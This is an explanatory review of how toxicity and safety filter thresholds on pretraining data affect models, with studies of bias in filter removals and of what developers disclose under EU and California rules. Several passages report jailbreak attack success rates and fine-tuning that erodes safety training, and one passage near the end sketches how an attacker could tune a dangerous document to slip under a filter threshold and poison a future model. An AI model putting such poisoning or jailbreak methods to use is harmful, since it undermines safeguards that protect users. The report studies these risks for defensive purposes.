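The rule gives up some F1 for recall, which suits a team that mainly wants to keep unsafe text out of its safest data. If the two classifiers made independent mistakes, the rule would catch 85% of pages rated 3 or more, but it catches 75%, so the classifiers tend to miss the same pages. A page is rated 1 for saying "damn" or mentioning alcohol, which Llama Guard isn't meant to flag, so the first two rows look worse than they are.

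Taking the higher score also means one classifier's false alarm is enough to flag a page. Some false alarms are hard to foresee. Llama 3.1-8B, which the team tried and rejected, gave a student's article about motorised sunglasses 4 out of 5 for supposedly suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure.

### Five thresholds on one scorer

Longpre and colleagues ran the main threshold sweep for toxicity. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 (without its word list) and The Pile, after removing documents that scored above a given Perspective threshold. The table gives the C4 results as percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered data.

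| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
| Remove scores below 0.06 | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

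The strictest threshold halved toxic output but removed 39% of the data. When the prompt was toxic, the rate of toxic output fell only from 85% to 55%. Some of the test prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of web excerpts. *RealToxicityPrompts* had reported a similar result for models given extra pretraining to make them less toxic. They were less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but prompts could still elicit it.

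One reason to discount the fall in toxic output is that Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the model's output. If it fails to detect some kind of abuse, the filter leaves it in the data and the test doesn't count it in the output.

The drop in the models' ability to recognise toxic text is more surprising, because Longpre and colleagues trained every model on labelled examples of such text before testing it, and this did not make up for what the filter had removed. Most of the drop at the strictest threshold came from DynaHate, a test that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on its hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

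Having less training data probably doesn't fully explain why the models got worse at question answering, although Longpre and colleagues suggest it might. A model trained on only the 46% of C4 that one of their quality filters kept still answered questions 0.7% better than the model trained on unfiltered data. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as average and had higher text quality than those with low scores. Books, for example, often combine good prose with swearing and sex. A strict toxicity threshold therefore probably removes a lot of fiction and other long, well-written text.

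The last row of the table is consistent with this. Removing the 8% of data with the lowest toxicity scores improved recognition and question answering, but it also made the model more toxic. Differences of a point or two could be noise, since only one model seems to have been trained for each filter, but the steady decline down the first five rows is less likely to be.

On C4, the word list cut toxic output by 26%. A Perspective threshold that removed as much data would probably have cut it by about 32%, based on linear interpolation between the results at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5. On The Pile, the same calculation gives almost no difference between the two methods.

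All of Longpre and colleagues' quality filters increased the model's toxic output, even an inverted one that removed the best text. A developer who tightens a quality threshold may therefore also need a stricter toxicity threshold to keep the model's output from becoming more toxic.

### Is a model easier to correct if it has seen toxic text?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to behave well, so the toxicity of the finished model also depends on how well that training works. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025, not the Li and colleagues of DataComp-LM) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including some toxic data in pretraining makes the later training more effective.

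They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus an increasing amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

Their main correction method was steering. They looked for directions in the model's internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then pushed 30 of its attention heads (small components that combine information from earlier words) away from toxicity as it wrote. They also tried adding an instruction to the prompt, fine-tuning on good answers, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text measures how much each correction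 damaged the model.

| Correction | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
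| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but with any correction it was less toxic. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, its benefit for steering shrank, though the steered models were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

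The steering results need careful reading because steering at the same strength damages the 4chan model more than the clean model. Even so, the 4chan model has a large advantage on Toxigen, where weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, with far less damage. On RealToxicityPrompts, medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave about the same toxicity at about the same loss, so the advantage there is mostly limited to weak steering. Preference training is better evidence because it more than halved toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts with almost no extra loss.

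Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 automatically generated prompts meant to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, at least 80% of attacks succeeded on each model.

The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The paper measures a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and any other's,

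*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. In a tiny model with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and this difference shrank as they became more common. If toxicity is rare in the data, pushing against it will therefore disturb other things the model knows. In the larger models, simple classifiers that read single attention heads detected toxicity slightly better after training on 25% 4chan text, and more of the heads were very good at it.

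This experiment varied the share of toxic text in the training data, not the threshold of a filter, and the share that worked best is higher than an ordinary crawl would supply. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in common web datasets are toxic. The smallest share of toxic text that Li, Chen and colleagues tested was 5%, at which preference training reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts to 19.9, compared with 29.7 for the clean model. The results therefore support, at most, a loose toxicity threshold or none, for developers who will correct the model afterwards. They are weak evidence about what a large model needs, because the experiment used models with 1 billion parameters and fewer than 26 billion training tokens.

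### Rewriting and labelling the text

Maini and colleagues also found that removing unsafe text was not enough. They trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on data treated in a different way, then trained them all to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Every model then refused almost every harmful request. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken earlier safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

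| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on the refusals | 20.0% |

A language model did the rewriting. In one example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

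The researchers also labelled unsafe text by inserting a special marker at 5% of the positions in each unsafe passage and nowhere in safe ones. When the finished model writes, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. With all the methods combined, the success rate fell to 8.4%. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

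The second row of the table covers only the strictest threshold available, though people now use it as an argument against filtering. That threshold can remove a page for containing the word "hell" or mentioning a glass of wine. Removing only pages rated 4 or 5 might have lowered the success rate, but the team didn't try that. The five-point rise could also be noise. It didn't come from a general loss of ability, since the unfiltered model averaged 42.8% on nine standard benchmarks and the filtered one averaged 42.7%.

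The later rows are more convincing, but they don't show that filtering contributed anything. Each step adds new text to the filtered data, and some of that text shows an assistant refusing harmful requests, which is what the test measures. The comparison lacks a model trained on the unfiltered text plus the refusals and lessons. If that model did just as well, the filter would be unnecessary.

### Do these results conflict?

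The two papers' results conflict much less than their conclusions suggest, because the teams measured models at different stages. Longpre and colleagues found that training on more toxic data makes a model's output more toxic straight after pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues found the same before applying any correction. Both teams also found that toxic data makes models better at recognising toxicity. A developer therefore has good reason to filter strictly when releasing a model without further training, but less reason when the model will be corrected.

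The remaining disagreement is about how a model should see unsafe text. Li, Chen and colleagues would leave some of it unchanged, while Maini and colleagues would rewrite or label it. Li, Chen and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested two older methods that write a toxicity label into the training text. When prompted for non-toxic text, models trained with these methods had toxicity scores of 22.0 and 19.0 on Toxigen, better than the 4chan model's 29.1 with an instruction in the prompt. On RealToxicityPrompts they did worse, scoring 28.3 and 30.1 compared with the 4chan model's 24.8. Both methods are simpler than the one in *Safety Pretraining*, so the question is still open.

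A model also doesn't always need to have seen something to learn to avoid it. Rathi and Radford's models, which had never learned to predict medical text, were easier to train to refuse medical questions than unfiltered models were. Refusing a subject may be easier than avoiding a tone, because insults can turn up in a conversation about anything.

### Unsafe images from safe training data

Developers of image models set thresholds for explicit content early on. LAION, a non-profit that published billions of links to captioned images, released scores for how likely each image was to be explicit, so that people using the data could choose their own threshold. In 2022, Stability AI kept only images scoring below 0.1 to train Stable Diffusion 2. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. The company then loosened the threshold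 to 0.98 for the last part of training version 2.1.

Those releases differed in other ways too, so they don't show how much the filtering itself achieved. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this by training versions of the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model on about 8 million images, changing only the share that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them designed to produce unsafe images.

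With no unsafe images in the training data, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe. The figure rose to 20.6% with 1.2% unsafe images, 25.5% with 5% and 26.4% with 9.6%. Making 1.2% of the training images unsafe therefore added about four percentage points. The paper describes this as a 17-fold amplification, but it gets that number by dividing 20.6% by 1.2%, which includes the outputs that would have been unsafe anyway.

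Halving the share of unsafe images from 9.6% to 5% barely changed the model's unsafe output, while removing the last 1.2% lowered it by four points. A lenient filter on very contaminated data would therefore have almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern with Spanish stories, where the last few documents the filter missed had the largest effect.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into 8 million images and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. They had no measurable effect on outputs from harmless prompts, about 1% of which were unsafe whatever the training data. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

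Stricter filtering lowered the rate of unsafe output only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four different classifiers all called safe, which discarded another 14.7% of the images. With real photographs and other web images, filtered with the original classifier, the rate was 23.1%. The model can probably assemble an unsafe picture from parts that are safe on their own, much as a language model can learn a skill from ordinary material. Using a text encoder (the part that interprets the prompt) built to ignore unsafe meanings helped more, lowering the rate to 9.6%.

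Later training undid much of the benefit. After fine-tuning on a small set of attractive images, all of which the four classifiers labelled safe, the model originally trained without unsafe images went from 16.6% to 25.3% unsafe output. The other models' rates rose by less, but this model remained the safest. Training on mathematics had a similar effect on Maini and colleagues' language models, though the image models had no safety training to weaken. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model simply became better at drawing whatever people asked for.

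The results also suggest using different thresholds for different kinds of harm. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original data but accounted for only 0.8 of the four extra points, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8. Unsafe output showing hate or self-harm hardly depended on the training data. A developer who wants to discard as few images as possible would therefore be strictest about nudity and sexual content.

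### What C4's word list removed

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the pages that C4's list excluded into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the pages. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law or politics.

They then used a model trained on tweets to label each page's most likely variety of English. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. This disparity was unintended, as was the quality filters' bias towards writing from wealthier areas.

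These rates are alarming but somewhat uncertain. The dialect model was built on tweets and may be less accurate on web pages. Some words on the list may also make the model more likely to label a page African American English, which would exaggerate the gap. The list isn't the main reason such text is rare in C4, because the audit's figures imply that it made up only about 0.11% of pages before the list was applied and 0.07% afterwards. Either the crawl contained very little African American English, or earlier filters had removed most of it.

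The word list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read 50 of the excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most were the kind of page the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these inoffensive pages discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists at all. A higher threshold, such as a minimum share of listed words, would probably spare many long pages with a single match, but it wouldn't spare a short post that uses a reclaimed slur.

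### Who appears in the sentences that filters remove?

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from a 2024 crawl, found the names of people with Wikipedia pages, and looked up each person's gender and origin. They counted how many mentions of each group the filters would remove. For the two scorers that give probabilities, Perspective and a profanity checker, they used a threshold of 0.8. The study's "post-colonial" category includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

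| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| List of hate terms | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity checker | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
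| Quality filter based on Reddit-linked pages | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that toxicity filters make women even less visible in training data. C4's list, the fastText classifier and the profanity checker each remove mentions of Western women at roughly two to four times the rate for Western men. But the rates are low. The fastText classifier removes about nine of every 1,000 mentions of Western women and three of every 1,000 mentions of Western men. For Perspective, the gap is too small to matter.

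Part of the gap also comes from filters removing text they are meant to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions disappeared, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. The study counts who is written about, not who wrote the text, so it can't confirm or contradict the audit's findings on dialect.

The two quality filters removed far more mentions and took more from men. But they could not replace a toxicity filter. The one based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the toxicity filters flagged, so toxic sentences became about a quarter more common in what was left. This may help explain why Longpre and colleagues' quality filters made models more toxic.

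The choice of scorer determines what counts as harm. The profanity checker flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. At the same threshold of 0.8, Perspective flagged 459 sentences and the profanity checker flagged 2,155.

Neither removal study varied a threshold, but the earlier calculation for quality filters also applies to toxicity filters. If one group's toxicity scores average half a standard deviation higher than another's, a threshold that removes 1% of the lower-scoring group's pages removes 3.4% of the higher-scoring group's, and one that removes 10% removes 22%. The stricter threshold looks fairer by the ratio of the two removal rates, but the higher-scoring group loses much more of its writing.

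### Can a filter tell discussion from promotion?

One response to these problems is a classifier that considers context. Mendu and colleagues sort pages into three classes. "Toxic" pages promote harm, "topical" pages discuss it (a medical article on preventing suicide, for example), and "safe" pages do neither. They estimate that topical pages make up 3.4% to 10.6% of common web datasets and toxic pages at most 4.1%, so a filter that can't distinguish the two could easily remove more topical pages than toxic ones.

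HarmFormer is a classifier trained on 253,000 web pages labelled by GPT-4o. It takes up to 1,024 tokens of input and classifies the text separately for each of five kinds of harm. Its accuracy at identifying toxic pages varies a lot.

| Kind of harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92% | 88% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Illegal activity | 77% | 75% |
| Misinformation and ideology | 64% | 57% |
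| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% |

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, which made mistakes itself. On the 491 pages that experts labelled, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic ones, with a precision of 87%. HarmFormer is weakest on hate and violence, where mistakes are most likely to silence the people the filter is meant to protect. Many of its false alarms were news reports that quoted hateful statements without endorsing them. Changing the threshold to reduce false alarms would make the classifier miss more toxic pages, and vice versa. A good score for sexual content doesn't show that the classifier treats dialects equally. Testing that would require measuring removal rates for each dialect, as Dodge and colleagues did for the word list.

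Rewriting pages, as Maini and colleagues do, is another option, and it keeps the subject of a page that a filter would have discarded. It would have saved many of the pages on medicine and law that C4 lost. It does less to preserve dialect, because the language model replaces the writer's English with its own. Labelling pages keeps the original words, but if the classifier is biased, the model learns to associate a warning with the writing of the same people whose pages a filter would have removed.

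## What do developers disclose about their thresholds?

Builders of open datasets often publish their thresholds, along with the code and classifiers needed to apply them. Developers of leading commercial models usually say little more than that they filter their training data. The European Union and California now require developers to publish information about training data, but neither requires them to publish their thresholds or the share of data their filters remove.

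### What readers can do with each detail

A developer can disclose that a filter exists, which scorer it uses, where the threshold is, how much data it removes, how often it makes mistakes on real data, and how the developer tested the threshold. Most of these details are much more useful together.

Readers can't reproduce a filter if the developer discloses only that it exists. If the developer also names the scorer, and the scorer is public, anyone can run it on a sample of web pages and see which kinds of text score well. Readers who also know the threshold can apply the same filter to any text and see exactly which pages it would remove.

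A disclosed threshold is nearly useless without the classifier that assigns the scores. Chen and colleagues reported a threshold of 0.939, but Anthropic has not released the classifier, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a particular virology paper would score 0.2 or 0.95.

The share of text removed is easier to interpret than the threshold itself because it doesn't depend on the scorer's scale. If the scorer is public, readers can use that share to estimate the threshold by scoring a similar sample of pages.

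Error rates make it possible to estimate how much harmful text remains. If a filter removes a share *r* of documents with precision *P* and recall *R*, the harmful documents it misses make up *rP*(1/*R* − 1) of the original data. Suppose a filter removes 5% of 10 billion documents, with a precision of 20% and a recall of 95%. It catches 100 million harmful documents, misses about 5 million, and removes 400 million harmless ones.

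This calculation only works if the error rates come from the data being filtered, and measuring them there is hard when the target is rare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a good solution for a more mundane problem. Software that converts PDFs to text sometimes gets stuck and repeats itself, and Beam's developer, Reflection, built a detector for such pages. To test it, the team oversampled pages that were likely to be faulty, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection. Precision was 89.5%, recall was 92.0%, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. These figures imply that roughly one page in 180 was faulty. The same sampling method would work for a safety filter.

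When developers publish the results of a threshold sweep, readers can judge whether another threshold would have done about as well, even without access to the data or the classifier.

### From full releases to single sentences

Hugging Face's disclosure for FineWeb is among the most complete. The *FineWeb Datasheet* links to the processing code, the educational classifier, the Llama 3 ratings used to train it, the evaluation settings and the models from the data ablations. Where the paper and its supplement give different thresholds, as they do for duplicated lines, readers can check the code. The dataset also includes each page's English score, so users can raise the threshold from 0.65 to 0.8, for example, without rerunning the language classifier. They would have to go back to the crawl to lower it, because the dataset excludes pages that scored below 0.65.

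Reflection published less about Beam, but still far more than most companies. Its report gives the number of tokens before and after each filtering stage for four kinds of web page. The last stage removed 55% of the remaining general English text, 52% of the text on code pages and 32% of the text on science pages. Mathematics pages skipped this stage. Readers can tell from these figures how strict the filters are, but the report doesn't give their score thresholds. It does give thresholds for some smaller filters. For example, the team discarded PDFs if the text-recognition model's average confidence was below 0.8.

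Reflection also explains how it found its hand-written rules. A language model scored sample pages from 0 to 4, and the team measured each candidate rule's efficiency as the rise in the average score divided by the share of tokens removed. A rule that removed 10% of tokens and raised the average from 1.8 to 1.9 would have an efficiency of 1. The team then read pages that the most efficient rules would remove or keep, and sometimes adjusted a threshold or chose a lower-ranked rule. Another developer could copy this procedure but would probably end up with different filters.

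The same report describes safety filtering only in general terms. Reflection removed harmful content and personal information before pretraining, but the report doesn't specify the scorer, the threshold or the share removed.

The largest developers disclose even less. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* (a report on the model's abilities and risks) mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model's training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* partly credits changes in the pretraining data for the model behaving more as intended. The public summary, dated the day before the model's release, doesn't explain what changed.

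Google's descriptions are similar. Stranisci and Hardmeier quote the report on Google's Gemma models, which mentions rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content". In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the European think tank Open Future calls the Gemini 3 model card's account of training data very brief. Unusually, Moonshot has disclosed a filter's effect. News reports on Kimi K3.1 Pro give the model's score on a hacking test with and without the removal of hacking material.

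In this table, a dash means that the descriptions discussed here don't include the detail.

| Filter | Scorer | Threshold | Share removed | Precision and recall | Tests of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Public | 3 out of 5 | 92% | F1 of 82%, against Llama 3's ratings | Results for three thresholds |
| DataComp-LM | Public | Top 10% of documents | 90% of documents | – | Results for three thresholds |
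| Deep Ignorance | Described in detail | 0.0105 or 0.5 | About 1% to 9% of documents, depending on the stage | 44% and 98% for the keyword list, on a mixed test set | Models for several settings, one without published results |
| Anthropic's 2025 experiment | Described | 0.939 | – | F1 of 0.94, on synthetic documents | Curves covering a range of thresholds |
| Beam, English web quality | Described | Top 45% of tokens | 55% of tokens | – | Best setting at each scale, without scores |
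| Beam, safety | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | "Classification" | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Possible types listed | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma | Rules and classifiers | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | – | – | One hacking test, with and without filtering |

Most of the table's entries come from open datasets and research experiments. Anthropic appears twice, once for an experiment it describes in detail and once for a product whose filtering it describes in a single word. Readers therefore have to use the companies' published research to guess how the leading models' data was filtered, and a company may well use different filters for its products.

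### What 55 technical reports contain

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models to find out how developers dealt with harmful content in pretraining data. Their summary generally lists only the latest release in each model family, which leaves 37 entries. Thirteen of these describe some method aimed at harmful text, such as a toxicity classifier, a word list or a list of blocked websites. Another fourteen describe only choosing text from trusted sources or text that resembles good examples. For the other ten, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers found no method.

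Ten is probably a slight overcount, because GPT-4's system card describes removing erotic text with classifiers and a word list. The entry for Claude is also based on a document from 2023.

Many of the thirteen descriptions contain little detail. The Gemini developers wrote that they removed harmful content "based on our policies". According to the survey, the Llama 3 developers detected toxic text but left it in and used the information later in development. The survey doesn't count how many reports give a threshold. For harm filters, at most thirteen of the 37 could do so, and some of those methods, such as a list of blocked websites, have no threshold to report.

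The researchers also describe a decline in openness. Developers of early models such as BERT mostly ignored harmful content. Around 2021, after an influential critique of large language models, some developers began to publish their filtering methods and results. C4, for example, is available both with and without its filtering, which allowed Dodge and colleagues to audit the word list. Most developers of recent models release neither their filtering scripts nor the filtered data. Stranisci and Hardmeier think this is because interest has moved to safety measures applied after pretraining, but competition between companies seems at least as likely a reason.

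### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The companies must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Most of the form concerns where the data came from.

In the one field that deals with filtering, developers describe in general terms how they avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The European Commission's instructions exclude data selection meant to increase a model's capability, so developers don't have to describe their quality filters there. Filters against dangerous knowledge probably fall outside the field too, since a paper on how to alter a virus is usually legal to publish.

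Readers also can't use the rest of the form to work out what share of the data was removed, because developers report only the size of the data that remains after processing. They can report it by ticking one of three ranges, and the top range for text is over 10 trillion tokens.

These gaps are deliberate. The Commission writes that it designed the form to protect commercially sensitive information, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Developers may add more detail voluntarily, and the form has an optional field for other information about data processing. OpenAI entered "N/A" in this field in its summary for GPT-6 Astra.

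Regulators can get more information than the public. The Act requires most developers to keep technical documentation that covers methods such as cleaning and filtering, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this documentation with space for a general description of data processing. The code also lists filtering training data as one possible safety measure. A developer could follow the code without recording any thresholds, but the AI Office could presumably ask for them.

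California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. They have to state whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why. They could probably comply with one sentence saying that they removed low-quality pages to improve the model.

### How developers have complied in 2026

Few developers promptly published the summaries of training content that EU law requires. The obligation has applied to new models since August 2025, but *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes an exhaustive search that found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any in March, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

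The number of public summaries rose after the AI Office gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. The fine for a missing or inadequate summary can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin tracks compliance. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries on 7 August. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. Another 46 models appear to need a summary, but the researchers could not find one for them.

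AIAL grades each summary for transparency (how fully and clearly it gives the required information) and for usefulness. The grades combine answers to 242 questions, which the researchers weighted by their own judgement of importance (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Methodology*, 2026). Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 13 received a B+ or better for transparency. These came from organisations such as the French company Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5's got a C and a D+.

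A developer could get a grade of A+ without disclosing any thresholds, because the questions follow the Commission's form.

Even the one field on filtering often contains little. AIAL criticised Microsoft for writing that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, because readers can't tell whether the company did so for a given model. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI likewise writes that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. In August, AIAL also found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

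Chinese developers were slower to publish. In August, AIAL found a summary from only one, MiniMax. AIAL's list now also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Moonshot isn't on the list, even among the companies with missing summaries.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stricter enforcement may well lead developers to write fuller summaries, but it can't make them publish thresholds unless the Commission changes the form.

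### Voluntary documentation

Well before these laws, researchers proposed standard formats for describing datasets. Gebru and colleagues suggested datasheets, in which a dataset's creators answer questions such as whether they cleaned the data, whether they kept the raw version, and whether the cleaning software is available. Google researchers later proposed data cards, which summarise a dataset and explain the processes and decisions that shaped it.

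Both formats leave the amount of detail to the developer. FineWeb's datasheet lists eight processing steps, such as "FastText language filter" and "C4 quality filters", but gives no thresholds for them. This matters little because the code is public. For a closed model, the same eight lines would be almost all that outsiders knew about the filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports often follow such formats but describe their filters in very generic terms.

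The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers' openness out of 100, doesn't require developers to disclose thresholds either. In the 2023 version, a developer could earn a point for describing any filter against harmful content, even without giving a threshold. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

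A better format would have one row for each filter, with its scorer, threshold, retention rate and error rates. Reflection's table of token counts already gives the retention rates for 111 trillion tokens of web text in only a few lines.

### The case for withholding details

Companies have a commercial reason to keep their filters secret. When Reflection ranked web pages with its own classifier instead of Li and colleagues' public one, training became 1.35 times as compute-efficient, measured by how well the models predicted general web text. A competitor with that classifier could match the result on this measure with about a quarter less compute.

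This is a good reason to keep the classifier secret but a much weaker reason to keep the threshold secret, since competitors can't apply the threshold without the classifier. A published retention rate would save competitors some testing, even though the best rate differs between developers. Reflection evidently thought disclosure was worth giving competitors that help.

Open Future (2024) argues that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information about training content when there are legitimate reasons to publish it. This argument suggests judging each detail separately, though the think tank was not writing about thresholds specifically. Disclosing that a filter removed 5% of documents, for example, reveals much less than publishing the filter itself.

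Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Reflection could test the classifiers that Hugging Face and Li and colleagues had published, but nobody outside Reflection can run a similar test on Reflection's. Its team chose a small set of clearly good and clearly bad pages by hand, then measured the chance that each classifier would score a random good page above a random bad one. Guessing would score 0.5. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 0.52 and Li and colleagues' scored 0.65, compared with 0.91 for Reflection's own. The test was meant to be difficult and relied on Reflection's idea of quality, so it doesn't prove that the public classifiers are useless.

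For safety filters, developers also have to consider misuse. Someone with a classifier for weapons knowledge could use it to search the web for the most dangerous documents. They could also rewrite a dangerous document until it scored just below the threshold, then put it online in the hope that a future model would learn from it. Knowing the exact threshold would make the second attack easier, but both attacks require the classifier or a close copy.

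These risks don't justify withholding the share of data removed, which is of almost no use to an attacker. The case for withholding error rates is stronger, because a developer who admits that a filter misses 30% of documents on some subject is telling attackers where the model probably still has knowledge. With an open-weight model, however, attackers can find this out by testing the model, so secrecy mostly keeps the information from people who lack the time or skill to run those tests.

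Developers could let regulators or independent auditors test classifiers that are too dangerous to publish. An auditor could run the classifier on a fresh sample of web pages, measure its errors at the developer's threshold, and publish the results without releasing the classifier or the flagged documents. The developer would have to keep the original classifier and a sample of the unfiltered data, since an auditor who sees only the documents the filter kept can't tell what it wrongly removed.
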